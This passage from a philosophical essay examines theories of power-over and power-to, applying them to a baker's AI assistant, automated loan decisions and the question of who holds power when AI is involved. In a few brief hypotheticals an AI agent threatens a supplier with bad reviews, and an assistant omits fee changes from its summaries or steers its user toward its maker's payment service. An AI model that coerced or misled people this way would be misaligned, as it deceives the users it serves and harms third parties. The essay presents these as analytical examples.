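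Lukes has since added to the book without withdrawing the 2005 chapters. The third edition (2021) reprints them and adds two more, "Domination and Consent" and "Exploring the Third Dimension", which develop his theory through empirical cases. The latest edition, dated March 2026, has a new introduction on the state of the debate.

### Wartenberg on the people outside the relationship

In *The Forms of Power* (1990), Wartenberg argues that power-to and power-over are about different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups him with Hanna Pitkin, who also thought it a mistake to cover both in one account. In a passage reproduced on the website Social Theory Applied, Pitkin reasons that power-to need not be relational, because a man may have the power to accomplish something by himself, but nobody can have power over others by himself. Parietti credits Pitkin with anticipating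 the ability view's main argument, since she too defined power as a capacity. She evidently saw no conflict between saying that all power is capacity and saying that the two expressions carry different ideas.

For Wartenberg, A has power over B when A strategically constrains B's *action-environment*, which is roughly the actions open to B and what B can expect from each. A robber constrains a traveller's action-environment by making it dangerous to keep the money. A can also constrain B's action-environment without threatening B or even dealing with B directly.

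Tanabe modifies this account so that A has power over B to the extent that A controls B's "social situation". This is the set of actions B can really take, given B's circumstances and how B understands them. A man who overestimates his losses on an investment may never consider a trip he could afford. Tanabe also describes an accountant whose policy is not to tell clients about changes that leave them no worse off overall. When one client loses money on one investment and makes it up on another, she says nothing. She has done nothing unusual, but she controls part of what he knows about his own finances. The baker no longer has an accountant, but if the assistant's maker has set it to leave small changes in fees out of its summaries, the company now controls part of what she knows about hers.

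Wartenberg's account also brings in people outside the relationship. His example is a teacher's power to grade. A low grade narrows a student's options only because colleges and employers decide whom to admit or hire partly by looking at grades. Tanabe describes a subtle form of cooperation between teachers and college admissions staff, who don't have to meet. The teacher doesn't have to threaten her students to make them speak in turn, because they know she will grade their participation. Grades can also narrow the options students consider. A boy who has come to think of himself as a C student may never apply to a prestigious college, even one that would have taken him.

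If colleges and employers stopped looking at grades, the teacher would lose most of this power. She would judge essays just as well and mark them in the same way, but her students would have less reason to care about their grades. So we cannot tell how much power she has over them by studying only her interactions with the class.

The bank's power over the baker may depend on similar support. Suppose other lenders ask whether any bank has refused her in the past year, and her landlord asks too before renewing her lease. One refusal then makes it harder for her to get a loan elsewhere or renew her lease. If the other lenders stopped asking, the bank would have much less power over her, although nothing at the bank had changed.

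The people the bank relies on include its own staff. A year ago, the loan officer would have delivered a refusal to the baker, and he sometimes declined to go along with such decisions. Now the software delivers the decision, and the bank no longer needs his cooperation. An analyst using Wartenberg's account would notice this change even if the baker had never asked the officer for anything. The bank has more power over its customers because one of the people who could have weakened that power is no longer involved.

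In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) argues that some agents have power through social structure, even when the outcome depends largely on what other people do. He defends this idea against the intuitions that agents' power works only through their intentional actions and that it must involve some causal role in the outcome. If he is right, the teacher's power need not consist in anything she does to the colleges, since they already act on her grades.

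Another objection is that third parties don't distinguish power-over from power-to. Pansardi (2012) argues in *Power to and power over* that power-to is also a social relation, so the usual reason for separating the two concepts fails. The baker, for example, can do her accounts only while a company runs the assistant and a tax office accepts her figures. Morriss's reply to Pansardi also counts against Wartenberg, since the colleges may explain where the teacher's power comes from but not what power is.

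Wartenberg could accept much of this. A statement of power-over refers to someone whose options another agent can change, while "the baker can do her accounts" refers to no such person, however many people she depends on. The two statements are therefore about different things, though that may not be enough to show that one cannot be a kind of the other. Whether or not Morriss is right, an analyst who wants to know what would end the teacher's power has to know about the colleges.

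Wartenberg thinks power-over can benefit those subject to it. In Lukes's summary, he distinguishes domination from two kinds of beneficial power. One is paternalism, as when a law makes people wear seat belts. Wartenberg calls the other *transformative*, because the powerful party uses it to increase what the weaker one can do. Examples include teaching, therapy, apprenticeship and Socrates's practice of confusing young men in the marketplace so that they might come to know themselves. The baker's assistant could be transformative if it taught her enough accounting to manage without it. If it just does the accounts, she gets the results but stays dependent.

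### Haugaard on power-over that both sides gain from

Wartenberg separates beneficial power from domination. In a 2012 article, Haugaard argues that both work through the same processes. He also argues that power-over can be *positive-sum*, meaning that A's gain in power need not be B's loss and both may end up able to do more.

In a fair election for mayor, for example, the winner may raise a tax that the loser campaigned against and now has to pay. The winner has power over the loser by Dahl's definition. But the loser can still criticise the mayor, organise and stand again in four years, and may well win. Both candidates also gain from having an office whose decisions people accept, because it lets whoever wins get things done. If the loser's supporters refused to recognise the result, they would weaken an office that their own candidate might hold next time.

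The rules of the election also exclude some options. Neither candidate may buy votes or jail the other. Bachrach and Baratz studied exclusion as a way for the powerful to protect themselves, but Haugaard argues that exclusions also make justice possible. An analyst therefore cannot identify domination just by finding that somebody has kept an option off the agenda.

Haugaard (2020), in *The four dimensions of power*, draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault to add a fourth dimension to Lukes's three, and shows all four at work in Dahl's story of the policeman. The officer makes drivers turn. He can do so because a social structure makes him a police officer, and drivers help reproduce that structure whenever they comply. They and the officer also share an understanding of what the uniform means. Finally, drivers have learned enough self-discipline to obey the rules of the road even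 when they would rather not, whereas a driver with the temperament of a feudal knight, Haugaard remarks, would probably cut the officer's head off. This learning lets the officer command drivers, and it also lets them get home safely.

Haugaard argues that domination is usually *parasitic* on empowerment, meaning it works because it gives the weaker party something. An exploited worker may put up with an employer because the job brings a wage and a place in a group. Haugaard considers slavery an exception, but he thinks most exercises of power empower the people subject to them to some degree.

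This helps to explain how people's abilities can rise while their say over what happens falls. The company can steer the baker towards a payment service because she relies on its assistant, and she relies on the assistant because it is good. If it were useless, she would close her account and the company would lose its power over her. Her new abilities and the company's power grew out of the same arrangement, so an analyst should not treat her gains as evidence that the company has little power over her, since they may reflect how much she would lose by leaving.

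One can object that "positive-sum" makes unequal arrangements sound better than they are. Lukes made a similar complaint about the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, who defined power as a capacity to secure obligations that serve collective goals. Lukes thought this definition hid conflict, because it leaves no room to say that the powerful use those goals for their own benefit. In 2005 he allowed that the use of power can benefit everyone, "albeit usually unequally". If the assistant makes the baker slightly better off and its maker very rich, both have gained, but the baker may have less to bargain with than before.

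This objection is less damaging to Haugaard than to Parsons, because Haugaard keeps domination in his account and expects to find it mixed with empowerment. He also requires desirable power to be both positive-sum and of a kind that "respects all social actors as ends in themselves", so mutual gain is not enough. But this second condition is vague, and an analyst needs something to check. The election suggests checking whether those subject to power can hold its holder to account or later take the holder's place. The losing candidate may be in the winner's place in four years, and meanwhile has ways of making the winner answer for the tax. The baker has no such prospect with the company. She can leave, but she cannot take part in deciding what replaces the model she uses.

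### Where the three disagree

Lukes classes power-over as a kind of power-to, while Wartenberg treats the two as different concepts. Haugaard declines to choose because he thinks no general definition of power is better than all the others. In his view, words are tools for particular jobs, so claiming to have found the best definition is like a carpenter claiming to have invented the best tool. For example, the British Admiralty ordered sailors to call the left side of a ship "port" because the old word, "larboard", sounded too much like "starboard" in a gale, not because anyone had discovered that "port" was the true name.

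Lukes calls power an "essentially contested" concept, meaning that people will always dispute its proper use because their values differ. He thinks even comparing two people's overall power involves deciding whose interests count. Haugaard replies that Lukes still assumes there is a single definition to disagree about. Haugaard prefers to describe how power works before evaluating it, and he accuses Lukes of mixing the two tasks. Lukes sometimes finds power in patterns of group behaviour that nobody chose, but he also insists that the point of locating power is to assign responsibility.

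Haugaard's order of work is more practical for a case like the baker's, because people who disagree about whether the bank wrongs her can still agree that it can change her options and that she cannot change its policy. But the description will still involve value judgements. The bank can alter hundreds of small things about her account, and an analyst who records its power to refuse a loan but not its power to change the colour of her bank card has already judged that the loan matters more.

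Lukes and Wartenberg also differ over intention. Wartenberg's word "strategically" suggests that A constrains B for some purpose. Lukes counts unintended consequences as power so long as A could have foreseen them. He also counts inaction, citing US Steel's inactivity in Gary, Indiana. Suppose the company replaces the assistant's model to save money, and the new one happens to refuse to help with letters that complain about banks. On Wartenberg's account, it is doubtful that the company exercised power over the baker. Lukes would ask whether the company could have foreseen the refusals and whether it has since failed to put them right.

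### Whose options, through whom, and in which direction

An analyst who takes the relational view would first ask who can change whose options. The bank can refuse the baker a loan, tighten its terms or close her account. The assistant's maker can change what the assistant will write and which payment service she sees first. Since options depend partly on what people know, the analyst would also ask who decides what she finds out. The bank and the maker have this power even if they haven't used it yet. Lukes points out that journalists under authoritarian regimes often censor themselves because they expect trouble, without the rulers having to act. The baker may likewise have stopped asking the assistant for certain letters because she expects it to refuse, and an analyst who looked only at refusals would mistake the drop for an improvement.

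The analyst would then ask whose cooperation this power depends on. The bank relies on, among others, the lenders and the landlord who act on its refusals, and any staff who still handle its decisions. Each of them could weaken the bank's position by declining to cooperate. If software has taken over most of these roles, the relationship has changed, even if the bank's official powers are the same.

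Finally, the analyst would ask what the baker can do to the bank. She can move her account, but the bank will hardly notice unless many others do the same. A year ago she could argue with the loan officer and complain to his manager if he was rude, so she could affect his options a little, though he affected hers far more. She can no longer do that. She still has a vote, and a legislature could make the bank let its staff overrule the software. She would then have a small share of power over the bank as a citizen, though it would still have power over her as a customer. How much her share is worth depends on whether legislators have a practical way to find out what the software does.

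This record would not include the baker's website or her tidy accounts, but it might include her letters to the flour supplier. Now that she can read the contract, the supplier may find it harder to keep money it owes her. The assistant has therefore given her some power over the supplier that she did not have a year ago.

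## Testing whether power-over is only a kind of power-to

Both kinds of record would include the baker's new power over her flour supplier, one as something she can do and the other as a shift in power between them. If every case of power-over were like this one, the list of abilities would be enough.

People who say that power-over reduces to power-to may mean any of three things. The *classification* claim is that every case of power-over is a case of some agent's ability to bring something about. The *meaning* claim is that we can translate sentences about who has power over whom into sentences about abilities without losing any meaning. The *measurement* claim is that a list of what a person can do shows what power other people have over that person. Morriss's restatement of "A has power over B" supports the classification claim. But someone who judges whether AI empowers people by counting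 what those people can do relies on the measurement claim.

### Two bakers who can do the same things

Suppose Nora and Ilse run bakeries in neighbouring towns. Each uses an AI assistant to do her accounts, update her website and write to foreign suppliers, and the two assistants are equally good. Nora runs hers on a computer in her shop, using a model she has downloaded, so nobody outside the shop can switch it off or change it. Ilse rents hers from a company whose contract lets it close her account at any time without giving a reason, though it has no plans to do so.

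Ilse and Nora can do the same things this year. But the company can take most of these abilities away from Ilse, and it could use that power to get her to do things, such as switch to its own payment service. It has no such power over Nora.

The company's power fits the classification claim, because being able to make Ilse switch by threatening to close her account is an ability and belongs on the company's list. But the measurement claim fails, because nothing on Ilse's list distinguishes her from Nora. Similarly, every debt is an asset to the creditor, but a list of a household's assets doesn't show its debts.

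A defender of the ability view could reply that the analyst should list what everyone can do, including the company, and that this list will include the company's power over Ilse. That is true if the classification claim is true, but it doesn't help an analyst who has surveyed only bakers.

The defender could give a better reply, which is that the two lists do differ, because Nora can do her accounts even if the company objects and Ilse can't. But nobody would think of adding that item to the lists without first asking who might object, and the relational view starts from that question.

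### Pansardi and Morriss

Theorists usually separate the two concepts by saying that power-over is relational, since it takes two parties, while power-to is a disposition an agent has alone, as a glass has its fragility. Pansardi opened the main recent exchange about reduction, in the *Journal of Political Power* in 2012, by denying that power-to is any less social than power-over. She writes that the two expressions "refer to the same social facts" (quoted in Ekström and Stevanovic 2023, *Conversation analysis and power*). In both cases, she argues, someone changes another person's incentives and obtains an outcome. It makes no difference whether I do the thing myself, because others have agreed not to interfere, or they do it for me.

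For example, even when the baker bakes alone at four in the morning, an apparently pure case of power-to, she depends on other people. She can bake only because her landlord lets her use the premises and no inspector has closed them. The neighbour who hates the smell leaves her oven alone because he would be arrested if he broke in to smash it. Pansardi cites the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who analysed legal rights as relations between people, so that one person's right is another person's duty. On this view, the baker's right to use her kitchen is also her neighbour's duty not to interfere. Pansardi concludes that power-to and power-over are two aspects of one concept of social power, which we can distinguish in analysis but should not treat as separate concepts.

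Pansardi also argues that Dowding's own test undermines his distinction between outcome power and social power. The test varies everyone else's preferences, so to pass it an agent must be able to get the outcome even when other people want something else. Pansardi takes this to mean overriding their preferences, which sounds like social power. Anyone who has outcome power by Dowding's test would then also have social power, and the distinction would collapse.

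Pansardi shows that outcome power usually depends on how other people behave, but not that everyone who has it also has power over those people. In the example of the five flats, Carl gets his bicycle shed whatever Anna and Ben want, because he has three of the five votes. He does not get it by changing their incentives. In a secret ballot, they may lose even though they vote exactly as they would have if he had stayed at home. The baker's case differs slightly because her neighbour's incentives do matter, but legislators and the police set those incentives, not the baker.

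Morriss accepts much of Pansardi's picture. He even thinks her point about interdependence needs making against followers of the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. He thinks the same of a heavily indebted Irish property developer, who argued that the state could not seize his house in part payment because he had built it himself. But Morriss regards interdependence as a substantive truth about people that doesn't change the concept of power. Running requires oxygen, for instance, but oxygen is not part of what "run" means.

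Morriss is probably right about the concept, but his reply does little to support measuring power by listing abilities. If what people can do nearly always depends on others, an analyst who wants to know how long an ability will last has to study those others, whatever the word "power" means.

The two also disagree about whether Morriss's term "ableness" is needed. Pansardi would drop it, because she already uses "power" to mean what someone can do in the conditions that actually hold. Morriss thinks she has not shown that the term is redundant. The disagreement makes little difference, since Pansardi could say that the loan officer has lost his power where Morriss would say that he has lost his ableness.

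More importantly, Morriss wants to define "power over" more narrowly than Dahl did, to exclude the ordinary car buyer. He also considers the spatial metaphor in the word "over", which suggests that one party stands above the other. He allows that the metaphor might be peculiar to English, but cites research that found similar links between power and height in German, French and Russian. If he is right, "A is able to get B to do what B would not otherwise do" is a poor translation of "A has power over B", because it is true of the car buyer, who does not stand above anyone. So Morriss, the leading defender of the ability view, gives a reason to doubt the meaning claim.

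In her reply later that year, Pansardi argues that a relational reading best captures how social and political theorists use the word "power". Morriss had complained that she never defined power-over precisely. She answers that she was comparing two families of definitions and did not need to choose a single definition from either. Some current work in sociology supports her claim about how the word is used. Ekström and Stevanovic, for example, adopt a definition of social power as the capacities people have because of the lasting relations they take part in.

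But people who study social power could be expected to use the word in a social sense. By the end of the exchange, Morriss is defending an account of power in general, including a baker's power over a lump of dough, while Pansardi is defending an account of the term as social theorists need it, and both could be right.

Even if Pansardi is right that "power to" and "power over" pick out the same facts, those facts can give power to different people. Ilse's power to do her accounts consists partly in the company continuing to serve her, while the company's power over her consists in its ability to stop. A full description of their arrangement would include both powers, so an analyst who counts only what Ilse can do leaves out the company's power over her.

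### Battegazzorre's middle position

In *Some reflections on the power to/power over debate*, Battegazzorre (2017) finds the exchange inconclusive and proposes a position between the two sides. He thinks Pansardi went too far in denying that the distinction is useful, and perhaps even that it can be drawn. He also observes that Morriss's power-to is the broader concept, since it includes every instance of power-over.

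Battegazzorre separates a *relation* from a *relationship*. "Smith is taller than Jones" and "Smith has power over Jones" each state a relation. A relationship is the whole set of relations between particular people who deal with each other repeatedly, such as colleagues or friends. He thinks A has power over B only if B can form a realistic expectation of what A will do, based on how A has treated B or other people before. A could therefore have power over B before they have dealt with each other. To show why the expectation must be realistic, he borrows an example from the sociologist Dennis Wrong, in which a man with paranoid delusions refuses to leave his house because he fears that his neighbours will attack him. The neighbours affect his life a great deal, but nobody would say they had power over him.

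Dahl's measure gives the same verdict on this example as the ability view, so the example is not a special problem for the ability view. The man stays indoors whatever his neighbours do, so their actions make no difference to the chance of his staying in. Battegazzorre's point about expectations is still useful for Ilse's case. If the company has closed other bakers' accounts without warning, she has good reason to be careful about what she asks the assistant to write. If it never has, and the bad publicity would do it too much harm, her caution may be better evidence about her than about the company's power.

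Battegazzorre also stresses that B always decides whether to comply. Even giving in to a threat is an act of will, though not a free one. He quotes the French political philosopher Bertrand de Jouvenel, who wrote that the person spoken to decides whether the speaker will make history. So A's power over B usually depends on what B does, and often on what other people do.

### Abizadeh's formula

Abizadeh builds this dependence into his definition of power. In the article that traces the two meanings back to Hobbes, which first appeared in 2021, he analyses an agent's social power as a capacity to bring about certain outcomes with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. The formula has four places:

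- V, the agent whose power it is
- O, the outcomes V can bring about
- X, the agents whose assistance V has
- Y, the agents whose resistance V can overcome.

All of this holds within a given social structure, which Abizadeh calls *c*. Suppose V is an association of small firms and O is a law that requires banks to let staff overrule lending software. X would include the legislators who would vote for the law, and Y would include the banks that would lobby against it. The structure *c* includes the rules for passing laws. If the required majority rose from a half to two thirds, the association might lose its power even though it had the same allies and opponents.

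The core of the formula is a relation between an agent and an outcome, so Abizadeh sides with the ability view about what power basically is. But he argues mostly against theorists who try the opposite reduction, treating all social power as power-over. He blames their mistake on the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. Abizadeh argues that theorists who accept that social power must overcome resistance easily conclude that it must also be power over whoever resists.

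Overcoming someone's resistance is different from having power over them. Carl gets his shed despite Anna's opposition, but he does not get Anna to do anything. A doctor may get a patient to take a medicine he would never have taken otherwise, and meet no resistance because the patient trusts her.

Abizadeh adds that much social power involves no resistance, because it works through other people's help. He calls this *power-with*, credits the philosopher Hannah Arendt with drawing attention to it, and distinguishes three types: joint intentional action, strategic coordination and non-strategic coordination. Small firms act jointly when they sign a petition together. If each firm moves its account to another bank because it expects the others to do so, and thinks the bank will notice only if many leave, the firms are coordinating strategically. If each leaves for its own reasons and the bank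 changes its policy because so many have left, the coordination is non-strategic, and the firms can have an effect that none of them intended.

Power-over and power-with can also support each other. The members of a trade union have power over an employer because they can strike together. They may be able to do so partly because the union can expel members who cross the picket line, which gives it some power over each of them. Classifying the union's power as only power-over or only power-with would leave out part of the explanation.

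Abizadeh also departs from Barry and Dowding's shared approach. Barry, as Lukes and Haglund quote him, calls power "an inherently counterfactual notion" and equates it with an ability to overcome resistance. Suppose the baker can move her oven only with a friend's help. In Dowding's test, we vary the friend's preferences, and the baker's score falls because she can't move the oven in any world where the friend would rather stay at home. In Abizadeh's formula, she has the power to move the oven, with the friend listed under X. His version is more informative for someone in the baker's position because it shows whom she has to stay on good terms with.

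### Kolodny's revision

In *Partners and Patients*, a reply to Abizadeh, Kolodny (2023) objects that the formula makes all the power of agents social. The problem seems to be that either group of other people can be empty. If both are empty, the formula counts as social power even the ability to bring about an outcome with no help and no opposition, such as a castaway's ability to lift a boulder. Abizadeh has since observed that in a society even lifting a boulder depends partly on other people not being disposed to prevent it, for example because of property rules. That applies to most cases of lifting a boulder, but not to the castaway's, since no one else is there to prevent it.

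Kolodny keeps V, O and X but changes the role of Y. For him, V's social power is a capacity to bring about O with the assistance of X, *thereby affecting* Y. He calls the people in Y *patients*, in the old sense of those to whom something happens. He drops resistance from the definition, so he breaks with Weber more completely than Abizadeh does. The castaway's boulder is no longer a case of social power, because it affects nobody else.

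The two versions give different entries for some of the cases discussed so far:

| Power | With the assistance of | Despite the resistance of (Abizadeh) | Thereby affecting (Kolodny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carl can get the shed built | Nobody, as far as votes go | Anna and Ben, if they vote against it | Anna and Ben |
| The bank can refuse the baker a loan | Whoever maintains its software | The baker, if she objects | The baker |
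| The assistant's maker can give the baker a model she likes better | Its engineers | Nobody | The baker |

The last row shows the difference most clearly. The baker is pleased with the new model and would not have resisted it, so Abizadeh's formula gives no reason to mention her. Kolodny's formula does give a reason, because somebody else has changed what she works with. An analyst who wants to know who is subject to a company's power should use Kolodny's formula, since people who welcome one change have just as much reason to care who makes the next.

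Kolodny's version is hard to apply because almost everything affects somebody. The smell of bread affects a baker's neighbours, but few people would study the baker's power over them. The analyst has to decide which effects are important enough to record, and Lukes would say this requires a judgement about people's interests. Abizadeh's question about resistance is narrower and easier to check, and it is better for finding out whether a person could stop something, not just whether it affects them.

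### Classification and translation

Both formulas define power as a capacity to bring about outcomes, and both mention other people, which makes the classification claim look very plausible. Gilabert reaches a similar result in a different way in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*. He holds that agents have power over whether an outcome occurs to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it does, and he explicitly counts the shaping of social relations as one such outcome.

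Gilabert developed his definition partly in response to the philosopher Rainer Forst. Forst holds that A has power when A can move B to think or do something that B otherwise would not have. He calls this *noumenal* power because it works through what B takes to be reasons. Forst thinks that when A simply kills or imprisons B, A is treating B as an object and A's power has probably broken down.

Gilabert replies that a threat of prison works only if B believes that A is able to carry it out, and that this ability must itself be a power. Dictators also acquire weapons and prison cells to get rid of dissidents, whether or not this frightens anyone else. This matters for reduction because Morriss's restatement mentions only what B does. If the company closes Ilse's account, she doesn't have to do anything, but the company has still used power over her. The classification claim should therefore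 cover what A can do to B as well as what A can get B to do.

A harder test is power that someone has without acting. Abizadeh argues in his 2025 article that some people regularly get what they want because others anticipate their wishes. If an ability must be an ability to act, this kind of power is not an ability. But Abizadeh describes the core of all such power as a capacity to obtain what one might want, and someone who holds that power-over is a kind of power-to can accept that wording.

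The claim that power-over is a kind of power-to therefore holds, though partly because it is so weak. Nearly anything we would call a power is a capacity for some outcome, and knowing this does not tell us which outcomes to look for. In *Individually lucky, collectively powerful* (2021), Dowding defends the similar view that power is a simple notion covering different things in different contexts.

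The claim about meaning is weaker. Even if "power-to" and "power-over" always picked out the same facts, as Pansardi thinks, they could still differ in meaning. A triangle has three equal sides exactly when it has three equal angles, but "equal sides" does not mean "equal angles", and a child can notice one without noticing the other.

Ekström and Stevanovic apply the terms power-to and power-over to recorded conversation. They say that a person who can announce a decision without seeking anyone's approval has power-to, and that other people then have to adjust. So when a bakery owner tells her staff that the shop will close on Mondays, the same sentence shows what she can do and what she can impose. Ekström and Stevanovic conclude that researchers do not always need the distinction, but that it sometimes explains otherwise puzzling patterns, such as how easily a person who merely manages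 a meeting's agenda comes to control its decisions.

They also warn against inferring power from the words people use. "You must see a doctor" has the form of a command, but a friend who says it leaves you free to ignore the advice. To tell whether it is a command, we need to know who is speaking to whom and what can happen if the listener refuses.

We can translate Dahl's thin sense of power-over into abilities. The translation fails for the narrower sense that Morriss himself recommends, unless we add conditions that exclude the car buyer. We might say that A can get B to do what B would not otherwise do, and that B cannot easily leave or answer back. This is still a statement about abilities, since leaving and answering back are things B might be able to do, but we had to describe the relationship between A and B to write it. The ability view can therefore express everything the relational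 view claims about Ilse and the company, but only after someone has worked out what those claims are.

### Assisted and secure ability

We can use Abizadeh's formula to state the difference between Nora and Ilse. V has a *secure ability* with respect to another party, P, if V can still bring about the outcome when P stops helping, which removes P from X, and when P resists, which moves P into Y. V has an *assisted ability* if V can bring about the outcome only while P cooperates. Nora's ability to do her accounts is secure with respect to the company, and Ilse's is assisted.

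In some cases V needs no help from P but could not withstand P's opposition. For example, Ilse can sell bread from a stall in the square without the council's help, but the council could ban the stall. The simplest approach is to follow Pansardi and treat non-interference as a minimal form of cooperation. Ilse's ability to sell bread there is then assisted with respect to the council, and every ability is either assisted or secure with respect to any given party.

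We should count only the resistance that P could actually offer under the existing rules. Otherwise hardly any ability would be secure, because almost any stranger could in theory walk into the bakery and pull a plug. If a court would order the company to restore Ilse's account within a day, her position is much closer to Nora's than it would be under the contract alone.

An ability can also be secure with respect to each of several parties but assisted with respect to all of them together. Suppose three companies sell equally good assistants, and Ilse can move her records from one to another in an afternoon. Her accounting is secure with respect to each company, since she can switch if one drops her. It is not secure if all three refuse her at once, perhaps because they share a blacklist. And if all three rent their model from one developer, her accounting is assisted with respect to that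 developer, which she may never have heard of. An analyst who checked only the company she pays would wrongly conclude that her accounting is secure.

The same check applies to human control. If a hospital's managers can stop its scheduling software only by asking the supplier to switch it off, their control is assisted with respect to the supplier, even if the supplier has agreed every time. Their control would be secure if they could disconnect the software themselves and keep treating patients.

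The measurement claim is therefore false for an ordinary list of abilities, such as a survey of what people got done this year. It comes much closer to the truth if the list also includes whose cooperation each ability depends on. Ilse's entry for accounting would then include the company, and Nora's would not. Someone who holds the ability view can add this information without giup their definition of power. But the analyst would have to identify the other parties and find out what each of them could do, and couldn't learn most of that by asking Ilse what she can do.

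Even the repaired list can miss some cases. The company may steer Ilse towards its own payment service by listing it first, without withdrawing any help or resisting anything she tries to do. She can still choose any other service, and the list may show that ability as secure. The company may also read her letters to suppliers and sell what it learns to a rival bakery. To catch such cases, the analyst needs Kolodny's question about who is affected and Tanabe's about who controls what someone knows.

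The repaired list can exaggerate power as well. Morriss describes a buyer who has enough money for only one car, and so can buy B's or C's but not both, and asks what the buyer's power over B then amounts to. Similarly, the company can close the account of Ilse or any other baker who rents its assistant, but if bakers are its only customers, it can't close all their accounts without going out of business. A thousand bakers could each truthfully report that their accounting depends on the company, but it would be wrong to conclude that the company could cut them all off and stay in business. If they organised, they might find that the company depends on them too.

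## Deciding who holds power when AI is involved

Ilse knows who could close her account, but the baker whose bank uses automated assessments would find it harder to say who refused her a loan. The branch manager says the software refused it. But a developer built that software and sells it to several banks, and this bank's head office chose the pass mark.

A claim about power-over needs a holder and a subject. The baker is the subject here, and there are several candidates for the holder.

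| Candidate | What it can change about her loan | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| The software | Her score, within the limits of its design | The bank, by changing the pass mark or switching the software off |
| The developer | How the software weighs her records | The bank, if it can buy another product |
| The bank's head office | The pass mark, and whether staff may depart from the score | A regulator or legislature |
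| The branch manager | Nothing | Head office |

Head office seems the best candidate for who holds the power here. In other cases, the user holds it. If a baker's AI assistant finds a clause saying that her flour supplier owes her a refund, most people would say that the baker, not the assistant, has gained power over the supplier. Sometimes no candidate seems right, because many small decisions together caused a loss.

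### Whether software can fill the holder's place

The word "agent" causes confusion here. In law, an agent acts for someone else, called the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) starts from this sense and describes systems that carry out complex tasks on people's behalf. Engineers use "AI agent" for a system that pursues a goal through many steps. Such a system may or may not be an agent in the sense a theory of power requires.

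Dahl limited his relation to human beings and the bodies they form, which excludes software by stipulation. Morriss's definition seems broader, since it requires only that a holder be able to effect outcomes, but "effect" is stricter than "affect". Abizadeh, who cites Morriss on this point, gives the example of a man who is robbed after taking out his wallet to give alms. He helped to cause the robbery but did not effect it, because effecting an outcome means accomplishing something one favours. The loan software certainly affects the baker, but it is doubtful that the software favours any outcome, as effecting one would require.

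Dowding's social power requires an actor to change someone's incentives deliberately. The loan software changes what the baker can expect from applying, but not in order to get her to do anything. A closer case would be an AI agent that is assigned to get a lower price from a supplier and threatens to post bad reviews. Whether the agent acts deliberately depends on how much of a mind deliberate action requires. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) gives an account of AI agency that does not require humanlike mental states. On an account like this, the agent might count as acting deliberately if it chose the threat because it was likely to work.

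For Wartenberg, those who hold power are social agents, so an AI system would also need a social position that other people recognise, as a teacher has. Essay-grading software might come close to having one if colleges acted on its grades as readily as on a teacher's, though one could reply that the colleges are really trusting the school that uses it.

Lukes's account gives the least support for saying that software holds power. He ties power to agents whom we can hold responsible, and nobody can collect compensation from a program or fire it. On his view, the branch manager's answer just raises the question of who could have changed the software.

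### What follows if the system is an instrument

If an AI system is an instrument, its abilities count as someone else's, and the analyst has to find out whose. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) compare agents that platform companies run with agents that users control, for example on their own hardware. They expect platform-run agents to increase the companies' existing power by helping them watch users, direct users' attention and take more from each transaction. User-controlled agents would let users see and control what the agent does and what data it collects. Ilse's assistant is closer to a platform-run agent, and Nora's is closer to a user-controlled one.

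Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, treat the user as the one who holds the power. They argue that when someone exercises an entitlement through an authorised delegate, the delegate needs no entitlement of its own. An agent that logs in to the baker's account with a supplier to compare prices is therefore her means of doing what she was already entitled to do. But websites often block such agents. A preliminary injunction in Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Under such a rule, much of what the baker can do through an agent would be an assisted ability with respect to each platform it visits.

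Two parties can also use one system as an instrument at the same time. The baker may be using her assistant to get money from the supplier while the assistant's maker uses it to steer her towards a payment service.

### What follows if the system is an agent

If the system counts as an agent, it needs its own record, and the analyst has to ask who can stop it. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, want law and policy to treat some advanced AI systems this way, as a fourth kind of societal actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. Their claim is about what the systems do, and they leave open whether AI is conscious. They point out that AI systems screen job applicants, determine loan approvals and direct flows of information with minimal human involvement. They also cite Lukes to support the claim that such systems wield power in their own right. This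 is an odd use of Lukes, since he would want to know whom to hold responsible.

Their loan example shows a gap in the argument. Software may decide thousands of applications without anyone looking at them, while head office can still change the pass mark in an afternoon. The large effects show that somebody has power, but not that the software does.

Treating the software as an agent might also suit the bank, which could then blame the software. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) warns that delegation concentrates power and can diffuse accountability. It also argues that the power to stop an AI agent must never depend on the agent. This is good advice whether we call the system an instrument or an agent, because people who can't stop it have lost control of it.

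### Lazar's automatic authorities

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Lazar (2024) gives that name to automated systems through which some people exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what their options will be. He thinks AI also matters for power-to, but treats that mostly as a question of distributing new abilities fairly. He concentrates on power-over, which he thinks raises its own questions.

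He builds on Dahl's definition of power-over. Alice can shape Bob's behaviour by making his life better or worse, changing his options, or influencing his beliefs and desires. If she breaks Bob's arm, she has exercised power over him even if he does nothing differently afterwards.

Lazar assesses power by its *degree* (how large and robust its effects are), its *scope* (how much of a person's life it covers) and its *concentration* (how many people one party has power over). He thinks AI tends to increase all three. One of his examples is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In the past, he writes, no individual could influence bail decisions across several American jurisdictions except through the proper legislative and judicial processes. Now the chief executive of Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, can influence many of these decisions by choosing one understanding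 of fairness over another.

In most such cases, Lazar places the power with the people who design or deploy the system. If a program just applies rules that they wrote, it is their tool. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, adds that companies and other organisations have their own purposes in building the systems through which people now deal with one another. When he says that such a system exercises power, he usually means that it enables its designers or deployers to do so.

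Lazar also allows for exceptions. As a rough test, he suggests that A very likely has power over B if A can substantially affect B, could do otherwise, and is not under another agent's effective control. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude exercise power over their users. To train Claude, for instance, Anthropic wrote a list of principles and had a copy of the model rank possible answers against them. The first list drew on sources as different as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Many of the principles overlapped and none took priority, so the model did much of the interpreting. If the baker's assistant works this way and refuses to draft a letter, Lazar would say that both the company and the model exercise power over her.

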